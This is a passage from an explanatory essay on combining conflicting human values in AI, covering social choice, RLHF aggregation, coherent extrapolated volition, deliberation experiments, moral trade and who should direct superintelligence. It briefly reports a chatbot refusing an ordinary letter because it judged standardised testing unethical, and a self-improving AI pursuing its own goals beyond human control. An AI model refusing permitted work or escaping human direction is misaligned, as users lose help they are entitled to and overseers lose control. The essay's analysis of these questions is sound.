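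Giving priority to the worst off protects bloc 2 from a health programme that would bring it almost nothing. John Rawls defended a principle of this kind for a society's basic institutions, though he measured income, rights and opportunities rather than satisfaction. Identifying the worst off also requires comparisons between people. In its strict form, the principle would still rank growth above health even if health were worth a thousand to both bloc 1 and bloc 3. The milder prioritarian view from section 4 avoids this, but somebody has to choose how much extra weight to give the worst off.

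Some questions can be settled by majority vote alone. If the options lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, the middle person's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. In the office from section 1, three people wanted 18 degrees, one wanted 22 and one wanted 24, so the vote would settle on 18.

Using the median also discourages exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate something 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By giving it a 0, the third person lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. The median often suits budgets and speed limits, where the options run from low to high. Health, climate and growth can't be ordered that way, because each is somebody's last choice and the middle option on a line never would be. Solar geoengineering is a choice of one temperature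 only if people don't also care about rainfall.

People can also disagree about morality itself. In 2009 Bostrom described an imaginary parliament, an idea he was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely someone thinks it is to be right. One could instead allot the seats by how many people hold each view. The delegates bargain, so a faction that cares intensely about animals might give up votes on taxation to close factory farms. This gives small groups some influence on the matters they care about most, which separate majority votes would not. But somebody must still allot the seats and choose a voting rule. If three delegations had the same rankings as the blocs, majority voting would produce the same cycle.

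### How AI training already combines values

Developers of chatbots already combine conflicting values, often without meaning to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

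If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that about 73 per cent of raters will choose A. Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. This makes sense if all raters want roughly the same thing and occasionally make mistakes. If they want different things, a single score has to combine their views.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the scores combine raters' preferences by Borda count, which here ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Most of its users are well off, so they prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American scheme for poorer students. To add some numbers, suppose 80 per cent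 of users are well off and lose 1 from hearing about the grant, while the rest gain 10. Users would gain 1.2 on average if the chatbot mentioned the grant, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no statistical method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the rater cared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a population that hardly cares and one split evenly between two passionate camps can both produce a 50–50 result. They report that, under mild conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal what kinds of raters there are and how many of each. Developers could then optimise the sum of people's benefits, the product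 or some other combination, but they would still have to choose which one.

Another weakness of the Borda count is that adding a near-copy of an option can make that option win. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The chatbot then produces a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A now averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4, so B wins only because the paraphrase was added. Halpern and colleagues note that language models routinely produce paraphrases. Developers can give less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, but they then have to define when two answers are the same.

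Real reward models can do worse than any standard voting rule, because they must score all answers using the same limited set of features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model may rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. This violates unanimity, the most obviously desirable of Arrow's conditions.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction these methods can lose. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction any permitted system could achieve, divided by what the trained one achieves. If the best possible chatbot would score 0.6 out of 1 and the real one scores 0.3, the distortion is 2. Even with unlimited raters, no method that gets one comparison from each can guarantee a distortion below:

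(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

β measures how reliably raters choose the answer they like better. At β = 5 the limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get only 40 per cent of the satisfaction that was possible. The worst case involves a small minority who would gain enormously from one answer and a majority who slightly prefer any other. Everyone gets one click, however much they care.

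RLHF can do worse than this limit. Developers usually keep the trained model close to its earlier version, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof assumes that raters compared a very different mix of answers from the mix the earlier version tends to give, so the result shows the risk of bad data more than it estimates the distortion in any actual chatbot.

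An alternative called Nash learning reaches the best possible guarantee. It trains a model to do as well as possible against the strongest competing model, and it mixes the answers where preferences form a cycle. For the three blocs, it would recommend each priority a third of the time. That is sensible for a chatbot that answers millions of people, but for a single project that nobody can undo, it would mean choosing the planet's priority at random.

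Studies from 2026 suggest that who the raters are and how carefully they rate matter as much as the formula for combining their ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that excluding inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so removing the others makes the system stricter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that pooling everyone's ratings does the most damage where the data misrepresent people on questions that matter when the system is used. For example, a shortage of raters from malarial regions could badly affect a chatbot's medical advice but would hardly affect its poetry.

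Writing values down as principles doesn't resolve the conflicts between them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of training comparisons. Somebody then decides which principle counts for more, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that current methods give raters too much discretion over this with too little scrutiny.

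Conitzer and colleagues would have developers choose explicitly how to combine people's judgments. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of answers, a published voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model then learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer, and a formula chosen in advance combines the predictions. Arrow's theorem still applies to the jury's rankings. The second proposal can avoid it by using ratings, though adding them up assumes that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another. Under either proposal, people could at least see which rule the developers had chosen and object to it.

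Developers can also represent disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and it gives each answer a range of scores. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. When the new model judged each answer by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13 per cent, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Judging an answer by its lowest plausible score is close to giving priority to the worst off.

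*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three broader aims. A system might present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adopt whichever perspective a user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a given population would (distributional pluralism). The survey adds that developers must also say whose preferences define success. All three aims suit answering questions better than taking action. A chatbot can explain the case for and against releasing mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, but a system asked to act would have to choose whether to release them.

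Language models may contain this sort of disagreement themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' choices form cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A), which no single ranking can explain, and that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicts the choices better. A model's answer about which problem matters most may therefore reflect several different rankings rather than one.

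### Could one superintelligence be benevolent to everyone?

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argues that people's conflicting values can't be combined into one goal. He says any single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others, and would therefore be "incapable of being benevolent to everyone". He concludes that a single benevolent superintelligence cannot exist.

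His premises are largely right. No system can give all three blocs their first choice, and no advance in AI will change that. Any rule for choosing between the options puts some values first, as the sum, the product and the lowest gain do in the table. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be benevolent to someone without giving them everything they want. Every bloc gains from every option in the table. Bloc 2 would be disappointed if the system put health first, but it would still be better off than with no agreement, so it would be strange to call the system malevolent towards it.

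Some choices leave people with nothing, as when a doctor has one dose and two dying patients. The doctor can still wish both well and give them equal consideration. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If the two patients' claims are equally strong, the doctor can toss a coin. If one claim is twice as strong, a weighted lottery could give that patient a two-thirds chance. Harsanyi's sum can't explain why the coin toss is better than treating the patient nearest the door, since one person survives either way.

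Zuckerberg has argued only that we cannot satisfy everyone fully, which is different from claiming that we cannot treat everyone fairly. Gabriel (2020) takes up the question of fairness in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and that this doesn't require identifying the true morality first. He considers three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that different traditions already share, such as basic human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and the third is to use democratic methods and social choice theory.

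Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that the common aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. For example, if a landlord asks an assistant to draft an eviction notice, helping the landlord harms the tenant, and the three criteria don't determine whose claim is stronger. Gabriel and Keeling want such conflicts settled by principles that come from a fair process and that people could publicly justify to one another. A tenant might then lose their home and still have no grounds for complaint against the assistant, if the same principles would have protected them from an unlawful notice.

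Zuckerberg's best reply would be that people also disagree about fairness, and this has some force. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems in certain public roles must pay particular attention to the worst off. Someone who cares only about the total gain will not find this neutral. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to make an AI's answers legitimate where reasonable people disagree morally. If they are right, nobody yet has a method that would make a single system's choices acceptable to those who lose.

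But this objection also applies to democratic governments, which Zuckerberg holds up as a model. They too make binding decisions for people who disagree about fairness. A country has one tax code, and those who voted against it still have to pay. Most of them accept this if they had a say, if the rules protect their basic rights and if they have a chance of winning next time. A superintelligence that always served the same two blocs would leave everyone else without that chance, even if it followed its voting rule perfectly.

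In the same essay, Zuckerberg makes a better argument that whoever controls the only superintelligence has too much power. That would be a serious worry even if everyone agreed on values, since the controller might ignore them. His alternative, a personal system for each individual, would let people make their own choices on many private matters. But people share one climate, so their systems would still need one agreed target temperature.

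## Would people agree after reflection, and what is possible if they would not?

People who want different temperatures today might agree on one if they understood the climate better and had longer to think. An AI could then serve the values they would eventually reach, without choosing among the ones they hold now. In 2003, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate what people would judge best after such reflection, and a year later Eliezer Yudkowsky published a much more detailed plan. This approach works only if people's values move closer together as they think, which is far from certain. But people who never agree may still be able to make deals that benefit all of them, particularly if AI makes the world much richer.

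### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. An AI using coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, would estimate the volition of humanity as a whole and act on the parts that agree. Tarleton (2010), in a later paper with the same main title, presents CEV as a way to discover what goals people would want on reflection, so that nobody has to program in a moral theory.

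Yudkowsky would include everyone alive when the system starts and give its programmers no more weight than anyone else. If members of al-Qaeda were writing the first superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake, he would advise them to include the whole world. He thinks they would give him the same advice, since neither side could persuade the other to include only its own people. Animals would have no say at first and would count only if people, on reflection, wanted them to.

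The system then models each person's mind and idealises it in four ways. It adds knowledge, as with Fred and the boxes. It lets the person think faster and better, which might reveal a simpler way to get what they want. It makes them more like the person they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the system leaves the murder out of his volition. Finally, it models people growing up further together, arguing with and learning from one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

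Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person who supposedly has it. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one.

When the system combines people's volitions, it weighs each wish by how many people share it, how strongly they hold it and how clear it is. A strong, clear objection from 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. The system also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might be a good reason to stop people destroying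 the cheesecakes they have.

Ending malaria would probably pass this test, because almost everyone who understood the disease would want it gone, but wiping out the mosquitoes that carry it might not. If the system could not predict what people would decide about the mosquitoes, it would leave the option open and wait for them to decide.

Yudkowsky also accepts that people might agree on too little, even after reflection, for humanity to "want" anything in the required sense. He insists that the system must not guess in that case. It should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely. The designers could try another reasonable definition of "want", for example by extrapolating further, but they should not search through dozens of definitions for one that produces agreement. He thinks the plan may also need a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted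 outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

CEV was meant as a starting point, and its first output might be a constitution, a voting system or a completely different AI. Before he had finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement might make the starting point too hard to replace, and he began treating them as guesses about what people might later choose. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the whole proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

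Yudkowsky describes how his proposal could go wrong. If only 20 per cent of people would care about kindness even after reflection, the other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the voters themselves. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he would then be imposing his own values, and he expects that he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

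That leaves the Last Judge as the main protection, and a judge could easily make the wrong decision. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would find much of the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral improvements. A judge might likewise be horrified by the predicted future because it is a catastrophe, or because it includes moral progress comparable to the abolition of slavery. Detailed models of billions of people might also be conscious, in which case the system would harm many minds while finding out what people want. Yudkowsky hopes that less detailed models would be enough.

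### The long reflection

People could also do the reflecting themselves. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is fairly safe from extinction and works out what sort of future would be best. It might last for centuries. People would postpone decisions that later generations could not undo, such as redesigning human nature or dividing up other star systems. Most people would otherwise live their ordinary lives, and doctors could keep treating malaria, because a cure does not close off important options.

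This has a large advantage over CEV because people can follow the argument and object to each step. They would find it much harder to accept or check a machine's conclusion about what they would believe after a million years of thought. But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting first. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would require a world government strong enough to suppress competition for a very long time, and such a government might never decide that the reflection had finished. MacAskill recognises part of the difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox. People may have to make some institutions very hard to change in order to keep their values open to change.

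### The case for convergence

Some disagreements would shrink if people knew more. Parents who refuse a vaccine because they think it causes infertility want healthy children, as the vaccinators do, but they disagree about biology. Yudkowsky also argues that when people's wishes are combined, hatreds tend to cancel out because they point in different directions, as when two nations each want the other to suffer, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. So a group's kinder wishes might survive even if they were not especially common.

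At the end of his 2024 essay, Amodei makes the bolder claim that many different attempts to imagine a good world seem to "inevitably lead roughly here", meaning to a world of good health, wide prosperity, personal freedom and democracy. He starts from the belief, which nearly everyone shares, that children should not die of preventable diseases. From there it is easy to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and then that people should cooperate to provide it. In the same way, he argues, the belief that people should not hurt others without cause leads to consistent punishment and eventually to the rule of law. He thinks destructive impulses do not build on one another like this.

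He softens the claim within a page, saying that humanity was already heading this way "at least as a statistical tendency" and that his vision contains values and political choices that not everyone will share.

The history of utopias gives Amodei little support. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), nobody owns private property and households keep slaves. Plato's ideal city puts philosophers in charge and censors the poets. Amodei's own example is an Iain M. Banks novel in which a visitor from a free, generous society beats a cruel empire's ruler at the empire's favourite game, but this is weak evidence because Banks chose the outcome. Amodei could reply that More and Plato did not follow their intuitions about fairness far enough. That may be true, but the reply assumes that someone who did would end up near Amodei's views. Many people also do not extend their concern for their own children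 to everyone's, and some of them have thought about it carefully.

### The case against

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would reach the same values and act on them, even in favourable conditions. They accept that people now agree about a lot, but think this is weak evidence about what would happen later, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose and people can want them for incompatible reasons. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who thinks only pleasure matters may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters may find close to worthless.

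People also conform under pressure. The Mormon church practised polygamy until the American government pushed hard against it, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation that plural marriage should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. And nobody has reflected for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will stay close, but if they walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction will take them far apart.

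Much of the world has turned against slavery and towards equal rights for women, and this moral progress seems to be better evidence that people would agree after reflection. But people judge the progress by modern values, so history naturally appears to have been moving towards them. Some of it also happened because mistreated groups organised, protested and went on strike, but chickens cannot do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

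*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is right, careful thinkers could converge on those truths, but the Forethought essay warns that the truth might seem so strange that people would learn it and carry on as before, or avoid learning it. *Moral anti-realism* denies that there are such truths. People then have no independent truths to converge on, and their conclusions depend on their initial views and how they choose to reflect.

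For example, suppose two people each believe that pain matters equally whoever feels it, that farmed chickens suffer a great deal, and that cheap chicken justifies that suffering. An AI points out that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. One person gives up chicken, while the other decides that an animal's pain matters less than a person's. Both now have consistent views and neither has made a factual mistake, but they disagree more than before, and a more intelligent AI would have brought them to the same disagreement sooner.

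Better advice may not change people's goals. For example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after a thousand years of ethical study, they would give the money to strangers instead.

These arguments are strongest against the hope that humanity will achieve most of the value possible across many galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think only a narrow range of futures would do so. By that standard, even two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure could each create a future that the other thinks falls far short, because they disagree about which experiences are best. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. Choosing to end malaria requires far less agreement. Amodei's "roughly here" may be accurate enough for most of the diseases on his list but of no use in deciding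 what people should do with a lifespan of 150 years.

### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers can't test what people would believe after a million years of reflection, but they have measured what happens when people discuss politics for a few hours or days. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on the *Habermas Machine*, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped people could reach agreement through fair discussion.

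Participants in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree with. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose one. Participants then criticised the chosen draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version.

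The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. After AI mediation, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of around 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

A preference of 56 per cent is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The system also didn't check facts or keep the discussion on topic. More importantly, a group can endorse a statement because it is fair, because it is vague, or because its members have changed their minds. The rise in agreement suggests that some members did change their minds, though on a single policy question and for an unknown length of time.

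People may also be reluctant to let a machine mediate. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about deliberation with AI assistance were less willing to take part than those who read about human facilitators, and expected the discussion to be worse. So the groups in the DeepMind experiments may have been unusually open to AI mediation.

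The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polls*, which take longer and involve more preparation. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small moderated groups and question experts, then survey them again. For America in One Room, in 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend and also surveyed a control group that stayed at home.

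Some of the changes were large. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the participants still voted differently from the control group about a year later, a difference the researchers attributed to greater interest in politics.

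*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, 2007) reports another experiment, with the opposite result. About 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each with people from only one city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Agreement rose within the groups, as it did with the Habermas Machine, but the two cities moved further apart.

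This is a serious difficulty in working out what humanity would think if it had "grown up farther together", because the answer may depend on who talks to whom, and in what order. Fishkin's method mixes people and gives them balanced information, which seems fairer than leaving them to talk with their neighbours, but the organisers have to decide what counts as balanced before the discussion begins.

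Short discussions therefore provide good evidence that people's first answers are not fixed, and that information and contact with opponents can change them substantially. They provide almost no evidence about where people's views would settle, because a shift of eight percentage points in one session doesn't imply a shift of 80 points after ten. A more revealing experiment would be to set up a dozen separate assemblies in different countries, let each work on the same moral questions for several years, and see whether their conclusions became more alike. If the members of each assembly came to agree with one another but the assemblies' conclusions grew further apart, that would count heavily against CEV.

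### Agreeing for different reasons

People can share a rule without sharing the values behind it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that members of a UNESCO committee in the late 1940s agreed on a list of human rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

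Rawls thought such a consensus would be more stable than a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other because neither could win, and either might have stopped once it grew stronger. Someone whose faith teaches that belief must be free has a reason to tolerate others even when their side is stronger. Support for a malaria campaign could work the same way. A church might back it out of charity, a utilitarian foundation because bed nets save lives cheaply, and a finance ministry because healthy people work more. All three could sign the same plan, though they might disagree about what to fund next.

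Rawls was writing about people already willing to live with others on fair terms. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, looks for an outcome that would attract even rivals who care mainly about themselves. He calls it *Paretotopia*, after the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off by their own standards. He argues that if AI made the world vastly richer, almost every group could have far more than it has now, and fighting for a larger share would not be worth the risk.

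Suppose that two parties hold 1 unit of resources each, and AI raises the total to 2,000. Suppose also that each party's value is the natural logarithm of what it holds, so that every doubling is worth the same. An equal share is worth ln 1,000, or 6.91, and everything is worth ln 2,000, or 7.60. The second thousand units add only 0.69, because the party is already so rich. If the loser of a fight ends up with value 0, which on this scale means the 1 unit it started with, fighting is worthwhile only if:

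(1 − chance of losing) × 7.60 > 6.91

So a party should accept the equal share if its chance of losing is above about 9 per cent. The threshold falls as the total grows:

| Total after AI | Value of an equal share | Value of everything | Fighting is irrational if the chance of losing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 23% |
| 200 | 4.61 | 5.30 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 9% |
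| 2,000,000 | 13.82 | 14.51 | 5% |

If defeat would leave the loser with a thousandth of a unit, fighting over a total of 2,000 units is worthwhile only if the chance of defeat is below about 5 per cent. The threshold was 9 per cent before, and few wars carry a risk as low as 5.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on assuming that value rises with the logarithm of resources. If value instead rises in proportion to resources, an equal share is worth 1,000 and everything is worth 2,000, so a party gains on average by fighting whenever its chance of losing is below 50 per cent, however rich the world is.

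Even a small linear desire is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a ruler values resources logarithmically but also wants to build monuments, which add 0.01 to that value for each unit of resources. With only 1 unit, the monuments hardly matter. At 1,000 units, the logarithmic part is 6.91 and the monuments add 10. At 2,000 units, the logarithmic part is 7.60 and the monuments add 20. Including the monuments raises the threshold from 9 to 39 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this to happen as people get richer, because richer people will satisfy their ordinary wants and turn to those that are hardest to satisfy. These wants may be selfish, since somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

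### Moral trade

Even people with linear values can gain from a deal if they want different things. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord examined exchanges that both sides think make the world better. For example, a vegetarian might agree to give money to a charity for the poor if a donor to that charity agrees to stop eating meat. Each gives up something that matters less to them than what they get. Neither has to accept the other's morality, but each has to trust that the other will keep the bargain and would not have done the same thing anyway.

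The possible gains are much larger in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine most people wanting a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. The majority could take our galaxy and the minority the rest, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

For example, suppose two groups start with equal shares of 2,000 units of resources, 100 of which are near home. Each group has 50 units nearby and 950 far away. The first group cares only about the nearby units, and the second values all units equally. If the first group trades 900 distant units for the second group's 50 nearby ones, it goes from having half of what it wants to having all of it. The second group goes from 1,000 units to 1,850, or 92.5 per cent of the total.

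Groups with similar values may have less to trade. Two religions that want to fill the galaxies with worship of different gods want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Either might make a better deal with environmentalists than with the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such compromise a more promising route to a very good future than general agreement, provided power is not too concentrated and a majority cannot ban what a minority cares about.

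### Where the gains run out

Some people mainly want to have more than somebody else. If two rivals each care only about how much more they have than the other, an equal share is worth zero to both, whether the total is 2 or 2,000. Even if AI made palaces cheap enough for both to own one, it could not make each owner richer than the other.

Other people refuse to put a price on what they care about. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among those who treated the disputed issues as sacred, adding a material benefit to a deal increased anger and support for violence. Adding a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred, reduced both. An AI negotiator that offered such people a thousand times their present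 income for a holy site could easily make peace less likely. It might do better to look for an apology that both sides could bear to make.

A Pareto improvement is also measured from a starting point, which people often dispute. Suppose one party has 1.99 units and the other has 0.01 because the first stole from the second. A deal that gives them 1,999.98 and 0.02 units leaves both better off than before the deal, but the victim could reasonably refuse to call that a gain and ask for the stolen property back before discussing how to share the new wealth.

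Even two parties that start as equals can disagree about how to divide the 2,000 units. With logarithmic value and an even chance of winning, each would rather accept 45 units than fight. Any division that gives each party at least 45 units is therefore better for both than war, and Drexler's argument doesn't determine which one they should choose. Each might hold out for a larger share, believing the other will give way. This is one reason to agree on a division early, while the parties still don't know who will be stronger, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

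Threats are worse, because they let someone profit by threatening what other people value. In an example from the Forethought essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless he pays her. To add some numbers, suppose each has 1,000 units, and the cruelty would cost Alice 1 unit and lower Bob's value by 3. Bob would be better off paying her up to 950 units than letting her carry out the threat. He values resources logarithmically, which made him willing to avoid a war but also makes him easy to extort, since he can lose most of his fortune without minding much.

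If Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the animals suffer and nobody gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel much of the value of the future, especially if terrible things count for more than good ones. The kindest groups may also lose the most, because they care about many possible victims and are less willing to make threats themselves. Any system that helps people strike bargains therefore needs a way to stop extortion, but groups that expect to gain from threats have little reason to agree to one.

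Finally, some people will refuse the benefits. Amodei calls this the "opt-out problem" and compares it to the anti-vaccine movement. He fears a vicious circle in which people who make poor decisions refuse the technology that would help them make better ones, until they form a "dystopian underclass". He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them and hopes that better scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help, will change their minds. He also expects the problem to fade, since most people who complain about new technology end up using it when they can choose for themselves. Opposition has been much more effective when a whole society has to decide, as with nuclear power.

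He may well be right about treatments that clearly work. But he describes refusal mainly as a mistake, and it can also be a considered choice. The Amish decide community by community which inventions to accept, and many would see little appeal in a drug that doubled the human lifespan. A Pareto improvement has to leave people better off by their own standards, so something a person knowingly rejects does not count as a benefit to them.

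Such people can end up worse off even if nobody takes anything from them or forces them to change. If a farming family keeps its 1 unit while its neighbours rise to 1,000, the neighbours can outbid it for every field that comes up for sale, and its children may have nowhere to farm. To prevent this, the deal would have to reserve some land for people who refuse the rest of it, and the neighbours would have to give up a little of what they could otherwise have bought.

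## Who should set the tasks?

Reserving farmland for families who refuse the new wealth would take a law and somebody with the authority to pass it. Choosing a malaria target or a temperature for the planet also takes authority. Individual users, AI companies, a coalition of democracies, the public and international bodies all have some claim to it. Their claims depend on different ideas of what makes power *legitimate*, that is, what gives people good reason to accept its decisions even when they would have chosen differently.

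### Individuals

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that what people would direct it towards was an open question. He proposed giving everyone a personal version and letting them decide, arguing that progress had always come from people pursuing their own aspirations. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole.

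His August 2026 essay for Meta describes the plan in more detail. Everyone would have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career, finances and hobbies, with a private mode whose contents even Meta could not read. Within legal and safety limits, the agent would share its owner's values rather than Meta's. He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical. He thinks history has shown that there is no single objective answer to what makes the best life, so people should choose for themselves.

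He expects safety to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win a bad case, but if everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. He also wants companies to give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that officials can repair weak points in critical systems before the public gets the finished models.

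His examples of progress are a little selective. One is a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. This must be Michael Faraday, who did that work as an employee in the Royal Institution's laboratory.

Zuckerberg also makes a large exception to the rule that people set the tasks. He expects that any company that doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing towards improving itself will fall behind, and he accepts that such an AI would pursue its own goals. His safeguard is that people must direct the significant majority of the world's intelligence. But he says a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If it had 10 per cent of the computing and nobody else could copy its improvements, it would have about 92 per cent of the intelligence. He recognises this danger, and his main remedies are more computing for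 people and several companies reaching self-improvement at about the same time.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports some early reactions to the essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause on advanced AI, asked why Meta thought anybody could control something so much more capable than people. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

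The objection most relevant to the choice of tasks came from Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, he argued that climate change, pandemics and war require collective judgement and action, which better private assistants cannot replace. He also warned that people may become less used to compromise if they own a system that never requires anything of them. And the companies that own the data centres would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost.

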